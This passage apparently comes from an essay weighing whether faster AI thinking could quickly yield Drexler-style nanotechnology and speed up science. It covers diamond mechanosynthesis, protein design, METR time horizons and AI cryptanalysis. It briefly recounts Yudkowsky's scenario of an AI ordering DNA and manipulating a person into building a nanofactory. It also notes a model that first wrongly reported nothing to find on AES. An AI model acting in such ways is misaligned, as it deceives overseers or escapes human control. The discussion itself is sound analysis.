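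Smalley was wrong that controlled synthesis needs water. Industry makes silicon and steel without it, and chemists had shown in the 1980s that many enzymes work in almost dry solvents. Drexler wrote in a June 2004 letter, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, that he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions, but of none who would endorse his claim about water. The New Atlantis (2004) held that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler.

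But Drexler had answered the objection about the short list with calculations but no experiments, so it still stood. The US National Research Council reviewed the subject in 2006 and found that nobody could reliably predict which reactions such factories could use, how fast they would run or how often they would fail, and it recommended experiments.

If a machine builds Drexler's gear one atom at a time and misplaces 1 percent of the atoms, the chance that all 3,500 are right is about one in two quadrillion. For half the gears to come out perfect, the machine can misplace only about one atom in 5,000, unless it can find and correct its mistakes.

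### Ten months on diamond

The Nanofactory Collaboration tried to move from calculations to experiments. It was led by two theorists, Robert Freitas and Merkle, the computer scientist whose 1989 essay estimated the brain's computing power. *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots* (titotal, 2023), by a pseudonymous physicist who simulates nanoscale materials, recounts the project's history. The title borrows Yudkowsky's phrase for microscopic machines built of diamond-like material. Freitas and Merkle planned to place carbon atoms on diamond, build complex structures that way, run many tools in parallel and then build a nanofactory. They expected to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030.

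In one of their papers, they and their co-workers simulated a tool for the first step. Its tip carries a pair of carbon atoms, presses them onto a diamond surface and pulls away. There is no useful friction at this scale, so the tip has to hold the pair by bonding to it, then break the bond to release it. Lowering the pair onto the surface releases about 3 eV, so that half is easy. Pulling the tip away is harder, because lifting the pair off again takes less energy than leaving it behind. In the simulations, a tip containing germanium left the pair on the surface one time in five, and a tip containing silicon never did. Two loaded tips would also fuse if they touched.

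A later paper used a more advanced simulation, in which the germanium tip worked every time. The physicist found this hard to believe, but a reader suggested that the first paper had neglected the atoms' vibrations, which could favour the better outcome. Nobody has built the tool to settle the matter.

The only experimental team that joined the project was Philip Moriarty's at the University of Nottingham. Moriarty had started out as a critic of Drexler. His group spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurry images. Its microscope scans a surface with a tip that ideally ends in a single atom. On silicon, researchers can repair a damaged tip by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Clean, flat diamond surfaces were also much harder to prepare than silicon ones. The team switched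 to silicon and managed to flip atoms back and forth as a mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing any carbon atoms on diamond.

A faster thinker might have foreseen the trouble with diamond and begun with silicon, which would have saved most of a year. It would still have needed a microscope good enough to see what it was doing. The project had few people, however, and less money than its researchers wanted, so its failure is weak evidence of what a well-funded effort could achieve. Drexler complained in 2003 that American research had been held back by a belief that the goal was impossible. Running more copies of an AI could fix a shortage of researchers, but not a shortage of microscopes, sample chambers and people to look after them.

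Past forecasts suggest that enthusiasts underestimated the difficulty. Yudkowsky wrote in a 1999 essay, which titotal quotes, that in 1995 Drexler was giving 2015 as a rough date for nanotechnology. Yudkowsky himself guessed 2010 at the latest. A comment on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* cites a comparison of seven futurists' thirty-year forecasts from 1995, in which Drexler came last because he had expected complete assemblers by now. In titotal's estimate, which is a guess, nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the 2023 pace of research, if they are possible at all.

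### What anyone has built so far

Counting atoms gives a rough idea of how far there is to go.

| Structure | Atoms | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's initials, written in xenon, 1990 | 35 | People, with a probe microscope |
| Later design for a Drexler-style robot arm | 2,596 | Nobody yet |
| Drexler's planetary gear | about 3,500 | Nobody yet |
| Kilobyte memory on a copper surface, 2016 | about 8,000 | People, with a probe microscope |
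| Haemoglobin | about 10,000 | Cells |
| Typical DNA origami shape | about 500,000 | People, by mixing DNA strands |
| Motor of a bacterial flagellum | over 1 million | Bacteria |
| Assembler in *Engines of Creation* | about 1 billion | Nobody yet |
| *E. coli*, a whole bacterium | about 100 billion | Bacteria |

The microscope results are flat patterns because it is easier to slide atoms across a surface than to pick them up and stack them. Moriarty said in 2023 that nobody had yet assembled even a crude three-dimensional structure with a probe. The technique does have practical uses. For example, developers of quantum computers use probe microscopes to control where single phosphorus atoms go in silicon.

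Researchers can make much larger objects with DNA origami by giving up control over each step. They choose the sequences of many short DNA strands so that, when mixed with a long strand, the short strands fold it into a planned shape. They have made boxes and flasks this way, and one team made a DNA device that targeted tumours in mice. Chemists have also built molecular motors, lifts and an arm that passes a molecule from one side to the other when the acidity changes. They have built nanocars too, with a top speed of 300 nanometres an hour, at which crossing a finger would take about eight years.

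By late 2026 nobody had announced a non-biological machine that could build a copy of itself from simple molecules, as some bacteria can. DNA devices need enzymes or chemical plants to make their strands, and designed proteins are usually made by living cells.

### The case from biology

In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that self-copying microscopic factories already exist. An alga is a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, runs on sunlight and can copy itself in less than a day. Its ribosomes will build any protein if they receive the right instructions.

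They also explain that evolution would have missed better designs because it changes organisms one mutation at a time, and each change has to be useful by itself. If a structure needs five genes that each occur in a tenth of the population, only one individual in 100,000 has all five, so selection can hardly favour the combination. In giraffes, a nerve from the brain to the throat runs down the neck, loops round the main artery and comes back up, a detour of several metres inherited from fish. An engineer would reroute it, but evolution could do so only through intermediate giraffes that were worse off. A microscopic arm that moves individual atoms would be no use until it was complete, which could explain why no organism has one.

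Proteins have a similar history. The bonds along a protein's chain are strong, but the attractions that hold the chain in its folded shape are mostly weak, at most a tenth as strong as the bonds in diamond. Weakly held shapes tolerate mutations, which makes them easy to evolve. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a designer could do far better than proteins. Their example is Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell, a diamond or corundum sphere a thousandth of a millimetre wide that holds gas at 1,000 atmospheres. These spheres would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of red blood cells, enough for a person carrying them to hold their breath for about four hours.

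People can't build such a sphere, so the argument depends on there being a way for a superintelligence to do it. Proteins already make materials harder than themselves, such as bone and wood. A superintelligence could design proteins that build a simple arm out of a stronger material, then use that arm to build a better one. Only one of the possible methods has to work. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that physical possibility doesn't guarantee an early AI could do it, but they write that the job "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge".

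This is a much better plan than diamond tips on microscopes, and Drexler recommended something like it as early as 1981. It also avoids Smalley's objection, since the first machines would work in water. Its weak point is the step from soft proteins to hard machines. As titotal notes, a protein robot would not stop two diamond tools from sticking together, and a wobbly molecule in water seems a worse holder for such a tool than a computer-controlled microscope. In a separate exchange with Yudkowsky, titotal added that flexibility is part of what makes enzymes good at chemistry. These points don't rule out the plan, but it depends on a step that nobody has demonstrated.

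### How much better than a cell?

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell argues that nanotechnology has little room to improve on cells because they already work close to the minimum energy. He gives DNA copying as an example and argues that energy efficiency is the main constraint on anything that copies itself.

A rough calculation supports Cannell on the copying. Adding one letter to a strand of DNA breaks two phosphate bonds, which takes about 1 eV, given that a molecule of ATP supplies 0.5 eV per bond. Choosing one letter out of four involves two bits, and the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase them, is 0.037 eV at body temperature. The cell therefore uses about 27 times the limit. Adding an amino acid to a protein takes about 2 eV for a choice among twenty, or 25 times the limit. By Cannell's standard of about 1 eV for a reliable step in an irreversible machine, copying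 DNA is close to ideal.

However, cells are much less impressive at collecting energy. Crops store around 1 percent of the sunlight that falls on them, while ordinary solar panels convert over 20 percent. A machine that collected sunlight as well as a solar panel could have twenty times the power of a plant with the same area, even if it used energy no more efficiently.

A reader replied to Cannell that there are many kinds of efficiency besides energy, such as physical tasks per second, and that people are far from the limits on many of them. Nanotechnology's advantage over biology would probably lie in its materials. Diamond machines could work dry and at temperatures that would ruin most proteins, and they could cut through soft tissue. Speed of copying is a less obvious advantage. The machines in *Nanosystems* would double in number every hour by Drexler's cautious calculations, whereas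 *E. coli* can double in about twenty minutes.

Cells and machines also share some limits. *Grey goo is unlikely* observes that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, and a machine made largely of something rare would have the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by imagining machines made from the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. Cannell's argument therefore rules out a large reduction in the energy needed to copy information, but not useful machines that cells could never make.

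### A billion years with no laboratory

If thinking is the bottleneck, an AI should be able to replace most experiments with simulation. Quantum mechanics determines how atoms react, but solving its equations takes too long. One standard, highly accurate method takes time proportional to the seventh power of the number of electrons, so doubling the size of a molecule takes 128 times as much computing. A computer a million times faster could handle a molecule only about seven times larger.

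Most researchers use density functional theory, which takes less computation. Its computing time grows with roughly the cube of the number of electrons, so the faster computer could handle 100 times as many, but the results are less exact. Reaction rates depend exponentially on the energy barrier, so at room temperature an error of 0.1 eV in the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of about fifty. The simplest versions of the theory also leave out much of the weak attraction between neighbouring molecules, which matters in many nanomachine designs.

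A LessWrong commenter who runs a molecular nanotechnology company concluded that no amount of intelligence could make the technology work at the first attempt, and that developing it would take years of laboratory work, whether people or machines did it. The commenter wrote that the computations that are practical to run have misled people in the laboratory, and that nobody has the data to tell which shortcuts are safe. This is more telling than the usual scepticism because the commenter's company depends on Drexler's idea.

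Another commenter replied with a thought experiment in which 10,000 of the smartest engineers and scientists, immortal and with perfect memories, can think for a billion years. They may use 10³⁰ FLOP for simulations but can run practically no interesting experiments. The commenter asked whether they could design nanotechnology that works the first time, gave them about a 40 percent chance, and expected a superintelligence to be more capable still. The company's founder answered "absolutely not" and compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back, which another billion years of thought wouldn't make easier.

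That comparison goes too far, because known physics constrains how atoms behave, whereas nothing the guessers know determines the number of fingers. Researchers are also finding better shortcuts. In 2025 Microsoft released Skala, a version of density functional theory that uses a neural network trained on very accurate calculations on small molecules. It predicts the energies of such molecules almost as accurately as methods that require far more computation. Someone would still have to test whether it works for diamond surfaces and tool tips.

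The thought experiment is also generous to AI in how much thinking it allows. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, 10³⁰ FLOP would give each of the 10,000 engineers only about 3,000 years of thinking, even if they spent none of it on simulations. A billion years each would take over 300,000 times as much. The founder had objected that 10³⁰ FLOP was unrealistic because the largest supercomputer would need 30,000 years to perform it. That objection is much weaker now, because a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips could do it in about 19 months at their peak four-bit rate, though accurate chemistry needs much more precise numbers.

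Three thousand years of work by 10,000 gifted people would still be far more than anyone has put into Drexler's designs. It would surely produce better tools and safer reactions. But it can't be relied on to supply facts that nobody has measured and that would take too much computation to calculate. Moriarty's ten months of work on diamond turned up several such facts.

An AI could still run experiments, and *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page by Yudkowsky and Soares, lists ways it could spend less time on them. It could run many quick, unreliable tests in place of one slow, reliable test, or combine several tests and work out the separate results by reasoning. It could also build devices that run experiments faster. These methods are sensible, and human scientists already use them when they can. But they work best once there is a test to speed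 up, and the team working with diamond had trouble seeing the surface at all.

### Human hands

Somebody has to carry out the experiments, however well they are chosen. This is Nikita Sokolsky's main argument in *Contra EY* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's sketch of an AI that orders DNA by email, has the resulting proteins delivered and persuades someone to mix them into a first nanofactory. Sokolsky accepts that the AI would be far cleverer than people. But he argues that it would run on computers that can't move, so it would depend on people for research until it had robots good enough to replace them.

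Sokolsky estimates how long that research might take from the history of other new technologies. The Wright brothers flew after about four years of work, but mass-produced aeroplanes took another 23. The first mass-produced messenger RNA vaccine came 36 years after the first synthetic messenger RNA, and LEDs took about 30 years to become useful for lighting. He concludes that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could stop depending on people for its supplies.

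These figures don't separate thinking from testing, waiting or raising money. He counts 40 years from relativity to the atomic bomb, for example, but the first test explosion came only six and a half years after the discovery of nuclear fission, when governments had a reason to hurry. His figures show that new technologies took decades when people of ordinary speed developed them with ordinary budgets, but not how long the same work would take a very fast thinker with plenty of money.

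His account of factories is harder to dismiss. A reader he quotes explains that even highly automated factories make one set of products, and people have to refit them to make anything else. A new batch of computer chips takes 14 to 24 weeks from raw materials to finished product, however good the design is. An AI might shorten that, but it would first have to design faster machines and have somebody install them. A first nanofactory would probably need parts and instruments that no supplier sells, which would cause more delays of this kind.

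In the comments on titotal's *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots*, one reader objected instead that the essay mostly judged what human researchers could do soon, and so missed the argument about superintelligence. In reply, titotal said that the state of the research and its technical obstacles bear on whether an AI could build such machines quickly. Another reader asked what could count as evidence against a superintelligence's chances, if not the physical difficulty of the task. Others replied that diamond was only an example, and that engineered bacteria might work as well. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* argues that AI would be dangerous even if advanced nanotechnology were impossible. One reader thought people should still lower their confidence a little when a favourite example fails. That is fair for premise 3, because its supporters have relied on nanotechnology more than on any other example.

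### Proteins, where computing did help

Computing has clearly removed a bottleneck in one branch of nanoscale engineering. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and finding that shape by experiment could take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as an experiment, and within two years the company had published predictions for over 200 million proteins. Yudkowsky took some satisfaction in this, because critics had once asked him how even a superintelligence could solve the problem without a planet-sized computer.

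Sokolsky answered in 2022 that AlphaFold 2 predicted only one fixed shape for each protein and left out the metals and other small molecules that many proteins need. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, included those molecules, though it still mostly predicts fixed shapes. Limits on what AI can predict about proteins have tended not to last long.

Protein design has also sped up. A common task is designing a protein that sticks to a chosen target, such as part of a virus. Around 2022, the biochemist David Baker's group at the University of Washington typically had to test tens of thousands of designs for each target. In 2023, using its program RFdiffusion, the group needed to test fewer than 100 per target, and 19 percent of the designs worked. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery tested at most 20 antibody designs for each of 52 targets and found a working antibody for half of the targets. The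 number of designs to test fell about a thousandfold in three years.

A laboratory still has to make and test each of those 20 designs. It orders the DNA, gets cells to produce the protein, purifies it and measures whether it sticks to its target. If the protein is meant as a drug, it then needs years of tests in animals and people. Enzymes are harder to design because they have to guide a reaction as well as hold on to a molecule. Baker's group designed working enzymes from scratch in 2025, but the best natural ones are much faster. The route from proteins to diamond would need enzymes or tools for reactions that no organism carries out.

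AlphaFold also depended on its training data, roughly 170,000 protein structures that scientists had determined by experiment over about fifty years. No such data exist for machines that place carbon atoms on diamond, because no machine has ever done this. An AI could try to replace the missing data with calculations that take a lot of computing power, as Skala's developers did for small molecules, or it could direct experiments to collect the data.

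For proteins, slow human thinking was part of what held the technology back, and AI has already removed much of that obstacle. For Drexler's machines, the evidence suggests that the obstacle is more a lack of instruments and data, and the field is so small that a few hundred million dollars might change that. A faster thinker would probably begin with proteins, where every prediction is cheap to test, and would reach the untested chemistry of Drexler's machines much sooner than people would. It would then need people or robots to run the first experiments.

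## How far faster thinking speeds up research

Most research mixes thinking with something slower, such as growing cells, building equipment or waiting for approval. The speedup from faster thinking depends on the share of research time spent thinking, which differs greatly between fields.

### Ten years of work, thought about faster

Suppose thinking takes up a share *p* of the time a project needs, and everything else takes up the remaining 1 − *p*. If the thinking becomes *s* times faster and nothing else changes, the project goes faster by a factor of

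1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Amdahl's law applies here too, with experiments and delays in place of the work that copies of an AI have to do in sequence. The table applies it to a ten-year project for a thinker ten times as fast as a person and for one 10,000 times as fast, the speed Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up at *s* = 10 | Speed-up at *s* = 10,000 | What ten years becomes at *s* = 10,000 |
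|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 5 years and 4 hours |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 1 year and 8 hours |
| 99% | 9.2 | 99 | 37 days |

If thinking takes up half the time in a research project, a thinker 10,000 times as fast as a person will finish only slightly sooner than one ten times as fast. The extra speed makes a large difference only in projects where a person would spend nearly all the time thinking.

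The share of time spent thinking also depends on when you start counting. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, after trials in tens of thousands of people. A machine that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved a few days. But the design relied on decades of research on messenger RNA, and a good deal of that research was thinking.

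### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the slow part of a project as fixed, but a better thinker might find ways to shorten it. If the experiments take 1/*e* as long, the speed-up becomes 1/((1 − *p*)/*e* + *p*/*s*). With half the original time spent on thinking, *e* = 5 and a very large *s*, the project goes almost ten times as fast, instead of almost twice as fast. Once thinking is already very fast, cutting the experiments to a fifth of their length speeds up the project far more than any further gain in thinking speed.

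One way to speed up research is to choose better experiments. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes interviews with two leading contributors to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. They had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. A researcher who could tell in advance which ideas would fail would save the thinking and computing spent on them.

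Simulation can replace some experiments. More laboratories can run experiments in parallel when the experiments don't depend on each other's results. New methods can speed up a whole field. The Human Genome Project took 13 years to produce its sequence, and a laboratory can now read a person's genome in about a day.

Other omissions make the formula overestimate the speedup. Scientists often plan their next experiment while the current one is running, in which case faster planning saves no time. Faster thinkers also produce more ideas that need testing. So *p* can change within a field. Researchers arrived at today's mix of thought and experiment when expert thought was scarce, and they would probably choose a different mix if it were plentiful.

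### Thinkism and slow adoption

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, he imagines that an AI smarter than any human appears one day in 2045, and says that "not much" happens the next day.

Kelly's main examples are cancer and ageing. Nobody can work out how a cell ages by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. The experiments that would supply the data take days, months or years, and greater intelligence doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations can run quickly, but somebody has to check them against real cells, which takes as long as the processes in those cells.

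Kelly does expect such an AI to speed up science and to ask questions that no human would ask. His argument against the idea that everything will change within days is strong, but it does little to weaken a forecast of great changes within ten years.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that after a technology is invented, it spreads only as fast as people and organisations can change, and more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Factories, for example, took about forty years to gain much from electricity. Owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor, and the big gains came only when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

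Narayanan and Kapoor have also asked whether AI could slow science down. Scientists published about 500 times as many papers a year in 2015 as in 1900, but few people would say science advanced 500 times as fast. If the main shortage is of people with time to read, check and build on new results, producing results faster could make that shortage worse.

Their argument about adoption is strongest for drugs, machines and anything else that must pass through hospitals or factories, and weaker for results that can be used immediately. For example, a method for breaking a cipher needs no one's approval, and a company that develops AI can use a new model in its own research the day it is ready.

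### A century in a decade

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* sets out the best-known opposing case. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in high expectations of AI, but he trained as a scientist and worked in biology. He borrows from economics the idea that the value of extra intelligence depends on whatever else a task requires, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He lists five factors that can limit this value: the speed of the outside world, data, predictability, human permission and the laws of physics.

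The list overlaps a good deal with Kelly's essay, including the example of particle physicists who can't test their theories without a bigger machine. Even so, Amodei expects AI to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He imagines millions of copies of a system more capable than a Nobel laureate, directing laboratories as well as analysing their data. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. A small number of people make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests to him that talent is the scarce resource.

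His main example is the gene-editing method CRISPR. He writes that scientists had known since the 1980s about the part of the bacterial immune system it comes from, but took 25 years to realise it could edit genes in general. This overstates how much of the delay was a failure of thought. Researchers found the odd repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but no experiment showed that they protect bacteria from viruses until 2007. The editing method followed five years later. A cleverer scientist might have guessed the purpose of the repeats much sooner, but would still have had to run the experiment.

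Amodei's forecast amounts to a tenfold speed-up, which the formula gives when thinking takes 90 percent of the time. He expects the gain to come from AI running many projects at once and needing fewer attempts at each, and he isn't claiming that biologists spend 90 percent of their time thinking. He is very sceptical that AI could fit a hundred years of progress into one year, because experiments have unavoidable delays and many must build on earlier ones.

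Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates a similar speed for technological progress in general by counting human and AI researchers. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. Forethought estimates that AI's research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because each year models need about a tenth as much computing to run and companies have 2.5 times as much computing to run them on. Once AI does as much research as people do, most of the growth in total research effort comes from AI.

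Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because easy discoveries run out and people working at the same time get in each other's way. Allowing for both effects, Forethought calculates that making a century of progress in a decade would require about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. In its conservative scenario, effort grows ten-million-fold, which would be enough for more than 300 years of progress if research required only thinking.

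To account for experiments and equipment, Forethought raises the effort required about tenfold. This is the weakest step, because even a million times more thought may not replace a missing measurement. The paper's better argument is that abundant AI thinking would change how people do experiments. If a large telescope or a drug trial were the limiting factor, it would make sense to devote millions of years of AI work to planning how to use it and studying the results.

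The paper also points out that progress is an average over fields, so mathematics, computing and simulation could advance quickly while medicine stood still. Even a hundred years of progress in number theory would do little for patients waiting for a drug.

### Problems that get harder faster than computers do

Naam once made a different argument for slow progress, based on computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. His example was modelling large molecules, which is still hard even though chemists have trillions of times more computing per dollar than in the 1950s. If designing a mind is similar, each improvement will take more work than the one before.

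In a simple model, a mind of intelligence 1 can build one of intelligence 2, and the difficulty of building a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. Building the second mind takes 4 units of work. That mind can do twice as much work in the same time, 8 units, so it can build a mind of intelligence √8, or about 2.8. The next two generations reach 3.4 and 3.7, and later ones approach 4 but never pass it. If difficulty grew only in proportion to intelligence, each generation would be twice as intelligent as the last.

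The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, criticizes this reasoning for assuming that every generation has the same computers and the same amount of time. Ten times the computing power would raise the ceiling in the example from 4 to 40. Better programming, or chips designed for the task, can have the same effect.

Gwern's other objections concern what "hard" means. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem because, in the worst case, finding a perfect answer becomes hopeless as the list grows. But by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. People can also change a problem to suit a machine, as warehouse owners do when they put barcodes on the floor so that robots can always track their position.

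Chess and Go are also hard in this technical sense, yet machines beat the best players at both without solving either game. People face the same hard problems as machines, so to surpass them an AI only has to find better approximations. Gwern therefore argues convincingly against the claim that complexity will keep AI weak. But complexity still limits how far simulation can replace experiments, because someone has to check whether an approximation holds for a new material or molecule, often by making it.

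### The attack on HAWK

Cryptography, the mathematics behind secret codes, is close to a pure test of thinking because it needs no laboratory. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages to show who sent them. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it over two years.

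Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model working as a team of agents, found, developed and tested the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. One researcher, who was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography, gave occasional guidance. Earlier mathematicians had proved that a certain hidden symmetry would weaken a scheme like this if anyone could find it efficiently. One agent dismissed the idea too soon, but a second worked out how to use it. The attack cut the expected work of breaking a key in the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real data.

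Two years is about 290 times as long as 60 hours, but that ratio exaggerates the speed-up because the reviewers also had other work and other candidates to study. Cost is a fairer comparison. At $100 an hour, $100,000 would pay one expert for about six months. The model was not especially cheap, but in two and a half days it found an idea that the reviewers had missed. Finding that idea required only thought, as premise 3 supposes.

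Anthropic's second result shows how checking can become the bottleneck. The model also improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for keeping data private. It produced the main idea within about a week, although it first reported that there was nothing to find and a researcher had to send several messages to keep it working on the problem. Two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves that the idea was right. If discovery takes one week and checking takes four, making discovery instant makes the whole project only 1.25 times faster.

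The HAWK attack was easier to check than the AES attack because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key. The AES attack would need 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, far more than anyone could collect, so people had to check its reasoning. Mathematicians can avoid much of this delay by having a computer verify each step, as OpenAI did with its Navier–Stokes proof.

### How long a task AI can finish

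METR tracks this kind of ability with a measure called the time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI and fits a curve to the AI's chance of success as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to one half. An AI with a horizon of eight hours completes about half the tasks that take a person eight hours. The AI may need much less time, since METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

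In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were reporting horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). ErnestScribbler tested how much these results depend on METR's estimates of how long people take to do the tasks (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

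The tasks in METR's main measure have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update also tested models on work that depends on judgement. Models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is hard to train a model to choose a research direction because nobody can mark the choice until much later.

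Ordinary work inside AI companies is also messier than the tasks in METR's set. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take about nine minutes in Google's data and 16 minutes in OpenAI's. These times are 41 and 33 times shorter than the horizons he infers from benchmarks. Part of the gap exists because METR's testers are new to each task and so take longer than someone who already knows the code. His comparison is a good reason not to equate 27 hours with three days of a researcher's job.

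### When testing sets the pace

Scientists who work with cells, chemicals or instruments describe a smaller gain. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 45-hour week, that would let them do the same work about 1.2 times as fast.

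About 41 percent of the scientists also said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. A larger backlog can be useful, since testing the best of fifty ideas is better than testing the only one available. But the growth suggests that ideas were not the scarcest resource for many of these scientists.

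People are poor judges of how much time they save. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by about as much. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to treat the seven hours as a rough figure.

Automated laboratories are meant to shorten the delay. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to a laboratory run largely by robots to find a cheaper recipe for making a protein outside living cells. The model designed the experiments, the robots mixed and measured the samples, and the model used the results to plan the next round. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of the protein by 40 percent compared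 with the best earlier recipe. People still prepared and loaded the materials.

Thousands of mixtures fit into one round because none depends on another, but each round has to wait for the previous one to finish. A model that thought 10,000 times faster would have shortened only the planning between rounds. To save more time, it would have had to learn enough from each round to need fewer rounds. Unlike most experiments in a medical school, the task also suited robots well, because it used small volumes of liquid, the reaction took hours and an instrument could read the result.

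An automated laboratory can also produce data faster than its software can interpret them correctly. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their A-Lab, whose robots worked around the clock, had made 41 new inorganic materials in 17 days. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues reviewed the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. The A-Lab's software had misinterpreted many of the measurements, often identifying a known compound as a new one.

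### AI research and the shortage of chips

Faster thinking speeds up AI research less than mathematics but more than biology. A computer can run the experiments, but these use expensive chips, and training a large model takes weeks or months. AI companies' own figures differ on how much AI has sped up this work.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and more investment in the organisation.

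Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a quite different view in an interview that The News International published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The two statements only partly conflict, because a company can release models more often without their ability growing faster. The October report is based on a measured index, so it deserves more weight until Google publishes newer figures.

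By contrast, METR's study of Anthropic found AI ability growing about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

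The formula shows how a large gain for individuals can shrink to a modest one for a company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If *s* is 12 and the whole company works twice as fast, *p* is 55 percent. The other 45 percent would be work that the model hardly speeds up, such as waiting for training runs. This is only an illustration, since METR regarded the staff's answers as very weak evidence.

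OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40 percent of their team's staff. The researchers clearly value the agents highly, but they would keep most of their computing power, which they need to test the agents' ideas.

METR has also compared what people and agents achieve for the same money, using the contest to train a small language model quickly. Contributors had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes, and METR estimated that each further 1 percent reduction took a person about 16 hours, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to spend on computing and running costs. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains of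 two older models were noise. The better agents were good value on small budgets, but people achieved more for the money above a certain budget, which was about $3,300 at most. Stronger models have come out since, so that threshold has probably risen.

### Where thought was the bottleneck

Progress in mathematics and in the search for weaknesses in codes and software was limited mainly by how much thought experts could give to the problems, since the raw material was already available to anyone. AI has produced its most striking results of 2026 in these fields, and the remaining delay is increasingly the time people need to check and understand the results.

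Both thinking and chips limit progress in AI research. Anthropic's experience suggests a roughly twofold speed-up so far. Choosing experiments better could increase that considerably, because so many of the ideas researchers now test fail.

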